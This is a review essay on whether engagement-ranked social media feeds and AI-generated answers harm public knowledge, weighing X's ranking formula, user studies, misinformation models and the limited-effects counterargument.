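# Whether AI-driven recommendation and content systems degrade public epistemics: evidence, mechanisms and contested claims

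## How feeds and AI answers select information, and what public epistemics means

Recommender systems are software that selects and orders items for each user from a large pool. They determine much of what people read and watch online, and chatbots and AI search summaries now answer many of people's questions directly. Critics say these systems leave the public less informed and easier to mislead, because companies tune them to keep people engaged or pleased. Others reply that feeds change most people's beliefs very little, and some researchers expect AI answers to inform people better than the sources they replace.

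### How a ranked feed works

A chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Most major platforms instead use engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a particular user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. In 2023, X (then called Twitter) became the first major platform to publish its ranking formula. That year, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan analyzed it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He found a standard design, similar to those its competitors use, so X is a fair example of engagement ranking.

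When someone opens X's For You page, software gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put this pool at some 1,700 posts in the 2025 version of the code. Filters drop posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that come from blocked accounts. A model trained on records of past behaviour then estimates, for each post, how likely this user is to take each of a set of actions. X (2026), in its own description of the code, lists fifteen of them, including liking, replying, reposting and lingering over the post, but also muting, blocking and reporting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

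score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Actions that suggest annoyance, such as blocking the author, have negative weights. The system then makes a few adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the page.

The probabilities in the formula are forecasts, which a better model makes more accurate. The weights are the company's judgment of what each action is worth, as Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. In 2023 Twitter weighted a reply at 13.5, a retweet at 1.0 and a like at 0.5.

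Suppose post A clearly explains a new tax rule, and many readers like it. Post B makes a sweeping claim about the same rule, and many readers want to argue with it. The sums below use invented probabilities and the 2023 weights for these three actions.

| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
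| Retweet | 1.0 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Score | | | 0.188 | | 0.435 |

If all three actions counted equally, A would score higher, 0.225 to 0.08. Because replies are weighted heavily, B scores more than twice as high as A. With likes and retweets at their 2023 weights, B overtakes A once the weight on a reply exceeds 3.6. None of the fifteen predictions on X's list is about whether a post is true.

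Each of these weights multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will react in a given way, not a count of past reactions. The unsigned blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* uses this to rebut a rumour that one report of a post to X's moderators cancels 468 likes, a figure reached by dividing a weight of 234 by one of 0.5. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny, and only a large weight lets it affect the total. Doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its audience. Narayanan notes that reach depends on a feedback loop between users and the ranker, which the formula alone does not describe.

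The meaning of a reply is contested. People reply to posts they object to as well as to posts they value, so a heavy reply weight can reward provocation. Li and Gao instead class replies as slow, thoughtful engagement. Among tweets with the same total engagement in their collection of posts from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for tweets that linked to low-credibility sites and 46.4% for tweets that linked to high-credibility ones. Changing the weights in their simulation of X's ranker did little to narrow the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it, even though these figures might suggest that a heavy reply weight would help better sources. They attribute this to adding weighted scores, because in any such sum a high chance of likes can make up for a low chance of replies. The two readings of replies are compatible, since a post can start a furious argument without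 linking to an unreliable site, and a false story can collect likes without drawing many replies.

Platforms also differ in which actions they count. TikTok relies heavily on implicit signals such as how long someone watches a video, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026). Twitter's 2023 formula apparently left out how long a user pauses on a post, though X's 2026 list includes it. Narayanan welcomed the 2023 omission because people stare at trashy content they would never choose to share.

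### What X has published since 2023

In a large 2025 update, X began using Grok, its own language model, to moderate, label and rank posts. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that the company released a new ranker built on Grok's architecture in January 2026. A further release in May added a small trained model that outsiders can run. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", so the model infers relevance from each user's history. The new ranker still uses the weighted sum to score posts.

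On 13 August 2026, X published the code that affects a post's visibility, along with a tool that shows users any labels that might limit their reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Li and Gao report that the ranking weights X published that month cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. In the example above, with the other weights unchanged, post B would still score higher, but only by 0.18 to 0.145.

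Such numbers go out of date quickly. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reported in early December 2026 (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*) that the weight on a predicted "not interested" had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72. He also found that X may now withhold the reply points from posts it labels as fishing for replies, but he could not confirm that the rule is in use because one switch is missing from the public code. This is one person's reading, and the details could be wrong.

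Published code leaves much of how a feed works unexplained. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through X's 2025 release. They found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Their audit covers only the 2025 code, and X's 2026 releases supply some of what was missing, including ranking weights. Even with a complete release, researchers would still have to study people to measure how the system affects what they believe.

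### One answer in place of a list

A feed offers a list of items, while a chatbot or an AI search summary composes a single answer. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) treats both as recommenders, but notes that social media systems suggest items while generative AI produces content on request. The reply is written by a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In AI search, software usually fetches some web pages first and the model draws on them, often with links. The system still selects information, but the reader no longer sees the alternatives it passed over. A feed user who doubts one post can scroll to another by a different author. The reader of an AI answer gets one text, in which the model may have hidden a disagreement between its sources or added a statement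 that none of them contains, though the reader requested the answer and can ask again. The two kinds of system are also merging. X ranks posts with a model related to its chatbot, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is combining language models with the recommenders behind Facebook and Instagram.

### What public epistemics covers

Public epistemics is how well a society's members and institutions form true beliefs, correct false ones and know whom to trust. No single measure covers all of this, so researchers measure parts of it, and one part can improve while another gets worse.

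- Exposure is what people actually have put in front of them, for instance the share of a feed that comes from untrustworthy sources (pages, accounts or websites that have repeatedly published claims fact-checkers rated false). 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) describes a finding of this type: X serves more ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger, to people who say they are Democrats. Seeing a post is some way short of believing it.
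- Belief in specific claims is what a survey records when it asks whether a given statement is true.
- Discernment is the ability to rate true claims as more likely to be true than false ones. A common measure is the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.
- Factual knowledge is what a quiz tests: who holds an office, what a new law does. A person can avoid every false story and still fail it.
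- Trust placed in reliable sources depends on where the trust lands. If people come to trust everything more, including the outlets that mislead them, nothing has improved.
- Attention is the time and concentration that people give to news and public affairs in the first place.

The difference between belief and discernment matters most when researchers test a remedy. Suppose people rate the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 4, giving true ones an average of 3.0 and false ones 2.0. A warning about fake news then lowers both averages by half a point. Belief in false headlines has fallen, and researchers who asked only about those would report a success. But discernment, the gap between the two averages, is still one point, and people now believe true headlines less.

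These measures all describe individuals. The definition also covers whether newspapers, courts and scientific bodies still catch their own mistakes, which surveys of users hardly measure.

### Why polarization is a different outcome

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing one. It can grow while everyone's beliefs become more accurate, for example when each camp learns something true and unflattering about the other, and it can shrink because both camps have accepted the same falsehood. Polarization of opinion is also independent of accuracy, since two groups can move apart because one has corrected an error.

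People understandably confuse evidence that readers have become more hostile with evidence that they have become less well informed, because an angry, misleading partisan post could plausibly do both. The research literature reinforces this confusion. Pappalardo and colleagues sorted 144 articles on the effects of recommenders into nine outcomes, among them polarization, radicalization, filter bubbles (a narrowed range of information produced by personalised selection) and echo chambers (groups whose members hear mostly each other). None of the nine is named for knowledge or the accuracy of beliefs, although a loose category called "volume", the quantity of some attribute, could in principle include quiz scores. They also cite a count of at least twelve definitions of polarization. An experiment on polarization therefore leaves the question about knowledge open, whether it finds no change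 or a large one.

### Algorithm, platform and content

Claims about what social media does to people often combine three effects that need different experiments to measure. The first is the effect of the algorithm, which researchers test by changing the order of posts on the same platform. During the 2020 US election, for example, a team switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The second is the effect of the platform as a whole, which is the difference between using Facebook and not using it. People who leave lose their friends' posts, groups, links to news and a daily habit, as well as the ranking algorithm. The third is the effect of particular content, such as what a false story does to someone who reads it, wherever it came from.

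Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Even if ranked and chronological feeds leave people equally well informed, both could be worse than no feed at all, and a particular rumour could still do damage in either. Changing the order of posts for some users also does not undo the influence of ranking on what people choose to post.

The best-known result in the field is Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues' 2018 finding that false news spread faster and further than true news on Twitter. Observers usually attribute this to the content of false news, which tends to be more novel and emotional. Li and Gao object that researchers cannot use records of past sharing to separate what people like to pass on from what the ranking algorithm showed them. Their objection is right in general, but it applies less to this study than to later ones. Vosoughi's data run from 2006 to 2017,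 and Twitter introduced its ranked timeline only in 2016, so for most of that period what spread depended mainly on people's own choices.

### Reading the effect sizes

Studies of feeds use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much an outcome varies across people. If scores on a news quiz have an s.d. of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 s.d. is two points. On a bell-shaped distribution, that moves a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile, while an effect of 0.5 s.d. moves them to about the 69th. An average effect can hide large changes in a few people. If one person in twenty shifts by a full s.d. and nobody else moves, the average effect is 0.05 s.d., the same as if everyone had shifted by that amount.

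Many experiments report an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between people assigned to a condition and people not assigned to it, whether or not they complied. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people to quit Facebook for a month and 600 do so. If quitting raises the quiz score by five points, the intention-to-treat effect is three points, because the 400 who stayed pull the average down. Comparing only the quitters with everyone else would mix the effect of quitting with any differences between people who are willing to quit and people who are not. Dividing three points by the 60% who complied recovers the five-point effect, provided that the request alone changed nothing and nobody in the comparison group quit. An intention-to-treat effect near zero can therefore mean that the treatment does not work or that few people took it up, and readers need the compliance rate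 to tell which.

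## The case that ranking by engagement damages public knowledge

Critics of engagement ranking argue that it can damage public knowledge even if platforms do not intend to mislead anyone, because the weighted sum used to rank posts rewards reactions and has no term for truth. People often react to posts they would not choose on reflection, so a ranker trained on reactions fills the feed with material its readers do not endorse. The people who react most are also unusual, and if their beliefs are less accurate than other people's, their likes and shares push misleading posts up everyone's feed. Politicians, journalists and ordinary users then notice which posts spread and write more like them, and readers mistake the result for public opinion. Any of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

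### Reactions and considered preferences

Platforms infer what people want from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2024), a theoretical paper by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, shows how this can go wrong when users have inconsistent preferences. Its model uses psychology's distinction between System 1, which is fast and impulsive, and System 2, which is slow and reflective, and gives every item a separate value for each. System 2 decides whether the user opens the app. After that, if the next item tempts System 1, the user consumes it, whatever System 2 prefers. If the item isn't tempting, System 2 decides whether to stay by comparing the platform with whatever else the user could be doing. The platform observes only how much the user consumes.

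In an invented example, a woman opens an app to read a friend's message, which she values, on reflection, at 8 units. Videos follow, and each one she watches leaves her 1 unit worse off, because she would rather be doing something else. If each video has an 80% chance of tempting her, she watches four on average before she stops, and the visit is still worth 4 units to her. The company then improves its recommendations until the chance is 85%. She now watches between five and six videos on average, so engagement has risen by about 40%, but she is worse off. At 90% she would watch nine and lose more than the message is worth, and if she foresaw this she would stop opening the app.

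Kleinberg and his co-authors derive both patterns: long sessions that people get little out of, and engagement that climbs steadily until users abruptly quit. The company in their model wants satisfied users but fails because it mistakes consumption for satisfaction. Engagement can also rise alongside user happiness when the platform finds items that satisfy both impulse and considered preference, but engagement data alone do not show whether this has happened. Li and Gao read such theories as treating the bias toward impulse as intrinsic to engagement ranking. They argue that the bias comes from how platforms add the predictions together, which a company could change while still ranking by engagement.

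Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one does not show whether users want more of what they click on. If the ranked feed is angrier, users may like angry posts and have had no way to ask for more of them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each person. They separately fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and reported how they felt about that side after reading the tweet.

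Twitter's engagement-based ranker picked tweets that were more emotional, more partisan and more hostile to political opponents than those in the chronological timeline, and readers thought worse of those opponents after reading them. But participants did not prefer the political tweets it picked. Earlier randomised experiments inside Twitter had found that people spend more time on the ranked timeline, so the time they spend there does not match their stated preferences about political tweets.

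Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader's side. People given such a feed might therefore be calmer but no better informed.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feed with people's broader values. The researchers recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They described each participant's values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19, which includes tradition, security, caring and the protection of nature. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values that posts expressed. For posts by accounts a participant followed, the researchers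 could see which ones X had promoted from the "Following" feed into "For You", and so which values the ranker tended to amplify.

They then checked whether the values a person ranks highly are also the ones that X amplifies. The measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The accounts people follow fit their values reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.30. The ranker's selection from those same accounts ran against their values, at −0.15. The figures differ by party and by type of reaction:

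| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the For You feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a preregistered replication, the amplification figure was slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04, but stayed at −0.20 for Democrats. The mismatch is therefore well supported for Democrats and doubtful for Republicans.

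Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which users reply to posts that offend them, X weights a predicted reply far more heavily than a predicted like, and users are then shown more such posts. Democrats would be more exposed to this because the posts that draw most engagement on X mostly express values that Republicans hold. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers have not tested it causally and have little data on replies, which made up 6.8% of the 961 reactions they recorded from 149 participants, or roughly 65 replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the institute that partly funded the work, goes further and reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table does not support that for likes and reposts, which both fit users' values.

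Some support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. According to 404 Media, he wrote that predicting replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies led people to see more of it. He added that X had since given predicted replies a fifteenfold boost when the post comes from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He published no data, so his statement is the only evidence for the size of the improvement.

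What people react to differs from what they endorse on at least one real platform. The effect on knowledge is less clear, because neither audit measured whether the posts were true or whether anyone learned from them. A feed could promote tradition over caring without becoming less accurate. Critics must also assume that people would, on reflection, choose more accurate material than they react to. That seems likely for many users, but people also tell researchers what reflects well on them, and some may prefer news that flatters their side even on reflection.

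### How likes and shares could favour falsehood

The model in Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement* (2026) deals with truth directly. There is some fact to be learned, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and it has a true value on a line. Each person starts with a private estimate of that value, and each news item reports one. Both sets of estimates scatter around the truth in a bell curve, so most people and most articles are roughly right. People then arrive one after another and go through the same steps:

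1. The person sees a ranked list. They can tell which side an item is on, though not how far it goes. Most people lean toward their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top.
2. Having read the item, the person may like or share it, which Germano and colleagues call highlighting. They do this only if the item is close to their own estimate, and people with extreme estimates are more likely to highlight at all.
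3. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further amount, η (eta). The platform re-sorts the list by popularity for the next person.

The second step produces the result. In the simplest version of the formula, the chance that a person is the highlighting type is 1 − exp(−z²/2), where z is their distance from the middle in standard deviations. That chance is 0% at the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

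After many readers, the clicks going to items that report a value y are roughly proportional to

(1 + η × h(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is how common such items are and h(y) is how many highlights they draw per click. If η is zero, people read items in proportion to how common they are, and most of what they read is close to the truth. Now suppose that accurate items draw 5 highlights per hundred clicks and extreme ones draw 20 (again invented figures). With η at 10, the first factor is 1.5 for accurate items and 3 for extreme ones, so an extreme item gets twice the readers of an accurate one. As η grows the ratio approaches four to one.

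Germano and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, raising η increases engagement, misinformation (the average distance between the truth and what people click on) and polarization (the gap between what the two sides read). In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the misinformation index from 2.4 to 3.6 and the polarization index from 1.8 to 2.8. This happens even though nobody in the model intends it and the pool of articles is unbiased. A small number of very active people end up deciding what everyone else sees, so Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms on each highlight, much as governments tax pollution.

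The result reverses if people in the middle highlight as often as people at the extremes. Most people start near the truth, so their highlights then raise accurate items in the ranking, and a larger η reduces both misinformation and polarization. Germano and colleagues expect this for film recommendations and reviews of services, and think it also happened early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when people were sharing practical advice and the subject was not yet partisan. For political news, they rely on data from more than 10 million US Facebook users, which showed that people with extreme views shared a disproportionate number of the political stories but not of the sport or entertainment stories.

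The model also places the truth near the middle of the political range, so extreme articles are always wrong in the model. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change when the truth lies far from the dividing line between the two camps. If a committed minority is right about a question, its heavy sharing could spread the truth.

In an extension, each camp gets its own ranking. This personalization raises engagement and polarization but hardly affects misinformation, because it mostly replaces errors on one side with equally large errors on the other. It therefore looks seriously harmful when only polarization is measured, but almost harmless when only accuracy is.

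*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) tested the mechanism on people. First, 432 US participants chose from randomly ordered lists of ten articles about a single news event, taken from outlets across the political range. Participants were about 9% more likely to click on an article for each position higher it appeared on the list, and they favoured articles from their own side. After clicking, 50% of far-left and 47% of far-right participants said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

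In a second experiment, each of 1,534 participants saw a list of articles ranked by earlier participants' choices. Some participants saw a common ranking based only on clicks. Others saw a ranking specific to their political camp, in which a click added one point and a like or share added 100 more. With these personalized rankings, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist articles sat near the top of the clicks-only ranking, at an average position of 2.4. In the personalized ranking for right-leaning participants, centrist articles fell to 5.5 and far-right articles rose to 3.2.

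Real people made these choices, so the feedback loop is more than a theoretical possibility. But the experiment changed personalization and the reward for highlighting at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. Personalization had the stronger effect in the team's simulations, and in Germano and colleagues' model it is the part that has almost no effect on misinformation. Participants' enthusiasm for highlighting also varied much less than the model assumes, since centrists, who hardly ever highlight in the model, did so fairly often. D'Ignazi and colleagues also classified articles by their outlets' politics without checking their accuracy, and they measured clicks rather than beliefs.

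Evidence from Facebook also tests the model's prediction about polarization but not its prediction about misinformation, which remains a theoretical result. In January 2018 Facebook introduced its "Meaningful Social Interactions" update, which gave more weight to active responses such as shares and reactions, equivalent to increasing η in the model. Germano and colleagues used surveys from Italy and the United States to compare people who relied on the internet or Facebook with people who did not, before and after the change. They conclude that the update contributed to ideological extremism and affective polarization.

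Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* comes closer to measuring falsehood, because it sorts tweets from the 2024 US election by the credibility of the sites they linked to. Despite the paper's title, the average tweet linking to a low-credibility site received about a third as many impressions as one linking to a mainstream outlet, and low-credibility tweets drew 21% of the two groups' combined impressions. Li and Gao argue that X still gives these tweets more exposure than another scoring rule would. They propose lowering a post's score unless the ranker predicts enough replies and quotes. In simulation, this cut the low-credibility share of exposure by 3–8%, depending on the threshold, without reducing exposure for mainstream sources.

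The gate did not work on individual claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 tweets as misleading, unclear or not misleading, and found that the gate pushed the misleading ones down no further than the rest. They also checked 851 tweets to which users had attached Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact-checks. Nearly all of these notes rated the tweet as misleading, yet the tweets relied less on quick reactions than similar tweets without notes, so the gate would have treated them slightly better. Li and Gao's explanation is that predictions of engagement carry little information about whether a claim is true. If that holds generally, X's ranker would fail to hold false claims back, but the case that it favors them over true ones would be weak.

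### What people learn to post, and what they believe about each other

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that engagement ranking also changes that supply. He describes it as a selection environment in which people learn which messages spread, gradually changing what is available to read. Posters copy what did well and drop what did not, and generative AI makes it easy to try many versions of the same message. After a few years, even a person with a chronological feed is reading posts written with a ranking algorithm in mind.

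Clementson uses this to make sense of some conflicting findings. During the 2020 US election, changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds altered what they saw without measurably changing several political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), however, found that X's ranked feed moved opinion in a conservative direction. Both experiments tested whether a ranked feed persuades the person looking at it. If ranking has changed the supply of posts, it has done so for both the treated and untreated groups, so comparing them will not detect the change. This is a fair point about method, but it doesn't show that the supply has got worse. Because the theory is compatible with any null result, it needs support from other evidence.

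The best-known supporting study is William Brady and colleagues' *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They trained software to recognise moral outrage and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People whose outraged tweets drew more likes and retweets went on to express more outrage. Across two experiments, 240 participants on a simulated social network also learned to post more outrage when others rewarded them for it. Users whose networks were already ideologically extreme responded less to such feedback, apparently because they were matching the tone of those networks.

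Posters learn from feedback, both on a real platform and in the laboratory. However, the study did not vary the ranker, and the same learning would happen in a chronological feed where friends like each other's posts. Ranking plausibly strengthens it by showing posts that draw reactions to more people, which brings those posts more reactions. Professionals have also reported adapting to the ranker itself. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published extracts from internal Facebook documents in which company researchers recorded comments from a Polish political party. The party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, and attributed this to the 2018 update. This is one party's estimate, and it concerns the tone of posts, which can attack an opponent and still be accurate.

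The link to knowledge is more direct when the subject is public opinion. What other people think is a matter of fact, so someone who greatly overestimates how many opponents hold extreme views is wrong about a fact. *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024), by the psychologist Jay Van Bavel and two colleagues, argues that a small, very active and unusually extreme group produces much of what people see online, that platforms make this group even more prominent, and that readers then infer from it what is normal. The Pew Research Center documented such concentration in 2019, finding that 10% of US adults on Twitter had written 97% of all US adults' tweets about national politics.

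Another study that Brady led, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), found people making this kind of error. The researchers contacted Twitter users soon after they had posted and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people who read the tweets consistently overestimated that outrage, and those who spent more time learning about politics from social media overestimated it more. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the whole group's outrage and to think the group more extreme than it was.

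People make this mistake about single tweets, so it does not depend on ranking. But ranking could give them a worse sample to generalise from. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranker picked more hostile tweets. In Germano and colleagues' model, a reader who looks at content from the other political side sees more extreme examples of it when the ranking gives more weight to likes and shares. Together, these findings make a distorted view of public opinion the most credible harm to knowledge in the critics' case. This harm is still inferred from separate studies. A direct test would change the ranking and then ask people to estimate what others believe.

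### Retention, surveys and other platforms

Defenders of the platforms object that no sensible company maximises clicks alone. A firm funded by advertising wants people to come back next year, and users who feel they have wasted an evening may not. In the example of the woman and the videos, a company that tracked people quitting would have noticed its mistake. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) provides some experimental support. It compared recommendations that matched what people actually wanted, such as a sensational political opinion piece, with recommendations that matched what they ideally wanted, such as an even-handed report. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that cared about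 retention would therefore have a commercial reason to recommend the second kind.

Platforms do collect this sort of information. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies ask users about individual posts ("How interested are you in this post?"), train models to predict the answers and use those predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention. Milli and colleagues nevertheless consider the role of these predictions minimal. Survey answers are far rarer than clicks and so harder to predict, and engagement still dominates the score.

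This reply addresses the complaint that feeds don't reflect what people value, but it does much less to address the worry about truth, since users may be satisfied with a false story and come back for more. Ranking by stated values could also mean that people see only posts that match their values, a risk Epstein raised with 404 Media. His team has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds this way, and he has said it is not a cure-all.

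Another objection is that most of the direct evidence comes from one platform, X, at particular times. Milli and colleagues collected their data in early 2023, and Epstein and colleagues collected theirs in late 2024. X has since cut the published weight on replies and, if Bier is right, changed how it treats replies to friends. Both teams also relied on people willing to install a Chrome extension, so they mostly missed what people see on their phones. X is unusually political and argumentative, and replies from strangers are normal there. The complaint about impulsive choices would also apply, perhaps more strongly, to a video app that ranks mainly by watch time, but angry replies would matter less to its ranking.

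The theory implies that the effects should be weaker on sites with less ideological sorting, less concentrated engagement or less algorithmic amplification. D'Ignazi and colleagues propose looking at Reddit, Wikipedia and Bluesky, which earlier research suggests fit this description. If extreme material does as well there as on X, the ranking algorithm is probably not the main cause.

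## The case that the harm is overstated

Many researchers doubt that feeds have misled the public nearly as much as critics fear. They hold the limited-effects view, that feeds and misinformation do little to change most people's beliefs. The name comes from an older argument about the mass media. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), scholars believed the media had great power over opinion until studies during the Second World War found only "limited effects". Since the 1970s, some have accepted that strong effects occur, but only in certain audiences and circumstances.

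Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that commentators overestimate how much false and extreme content people see on social media. They also think commentators are too quick to blame algorithms for showing people this content and to treat social media as a main cause of wider problems such as polarization. They expect most of the harm from platforms to come from a small minority of heavy users, and want researchers to study those people rather than the average user.

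### How much false content people see

News reports about viral falsehoods usually give the number of people reached, but not the falsehoods' share of everything those people saw. Before the 2016 US election, posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans online, reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook. Budak and colleagues point out that these posts made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. At that rate, someone who saw 250 posts a day would have seen one from the agency every 100 days on average.

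Appel, Kim and colleagues, in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, found a similar contrast four years later. Networks of accounts that hid who was running them reached at least 37 million US Facebook users. Among study participants who saw any of this material, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed in the 41 days before the vote. The networks lied about who ran them but not necessarily about anything else, so some of their posts may have been accurate.

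Any such percentage depends on what one divides by, as the estimates that Budak and colleagues collected show:

| Total that researchers divided by | Share from untrustworthy sources |
|---|---|
| Political links seen on Twitter, 2016 US campaign | 6.7% |
| Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election | 5.9% |
| Web traffic in the US, UK, France and Germany, 2017–2021 | 0.1–4.4% |
| Americans' whole media diet, including television | 0.1% |

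The last figure is so low partly because most of what people watch and read, such as films and sport, isn't news. Almost any news source looks trivial by that measure, so the first two figures are more useful for judging how well informed people are. Even so, about 94% of visits to news sites went to sites not on the researchers' list.

Averages also hide large differences between people. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from untrustworthy websites. Budak and colleagues infer from such figures that heavy consumers mostly seek out this material. When Parler, a far-right social network, went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because people moved to similar sites.

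The most complete figures come from *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026). Meta provided data on all active US adults on both platforms as part of a collaboration with academics. The study counted a source as untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it publishing falsehoods at least twice. Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram.

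Exposure on Facebook was also uneven, but much less so than on Twitter. Nearly 80% of the untrustworthy content on Facebook went to 23% of users, or about 53 million accounts, which is too many to call a fringe. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), a trade-press report on the research, the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users got at least 14% of everything they saw from untrustworthy sources. Most exposure came from sources that users followed, rather than from recommendations or reshared posts. That supports the idea that people seek this content out, although a recommendation may have led them to follow the source.

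Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false content, because platforms moderate it less there. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding and handling false or misleading content, and only 13% of those hours went to countries other than the United States.

### Shares, surveys and belief

Outside researchers can usually count likes and shares but not views, so they often estimate views from likes and shares. These estimates can be badly wrong. Budak and colleagues cite a US study of Facebook in which fake-news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links with at least 100 public shares, but 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Studying only the widely shared links would have made fake news seem almost three times as popular as it was.

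The same gap also gives critics of engagement ranking an argument, because it suggests that false stories draw more public shares per reader than other stories do. A ranker that rewards sharing can therefore give false stories a larger audience than a different ranking would, even if that audience is smaller than share counts imply.

People also share false stories they do not believe. The psychologist Sacha Altay, another defender of the limited-effects view, points out that some do so to joke, express outrage or show which side they are on. He also thinks that surveys exaggerate how many people hold false beliefs. Luskin and colleagues (2018) examined 180 media surveys about belief in misinformation and found that more than 90% had no explicit "don't know" option. In their own test, 25% of answers were wrong when the questions encouraged guessing and 16% when they did not. Only 5% of respondents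 were both wrong and confident.

Rare and alarming behaviour is even harder to measure with surveys. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, 4% of Americans in one survey reported drinking or gargling diluted bleach. Litman and colleagues (2020) repeated the survey and traced such answers to careless or mischievous respondents, who were about as likely to report a recent fatal heart attack.

Better surveys therefore find fewer misinformed people but no more well-informed ones, because someone who guesses wrongly still doesn't know the answer. Altay accepts this. He thinks far more people are uninformed than misinformed, and that researchers should worry less about the few who read unreliable news and more about the many who read hardly any news or distrust all of it.

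### Why people might be hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers an evolutionary psychological explanation for limited effects. If people believed whatever others told them, speakers would exploit them, and anyone who stopped listening would do better. Since humans do listen to one another and gain a great deal from it, they must have ways to filter out most harmful messages. Mercier calls these mechanisms open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart.

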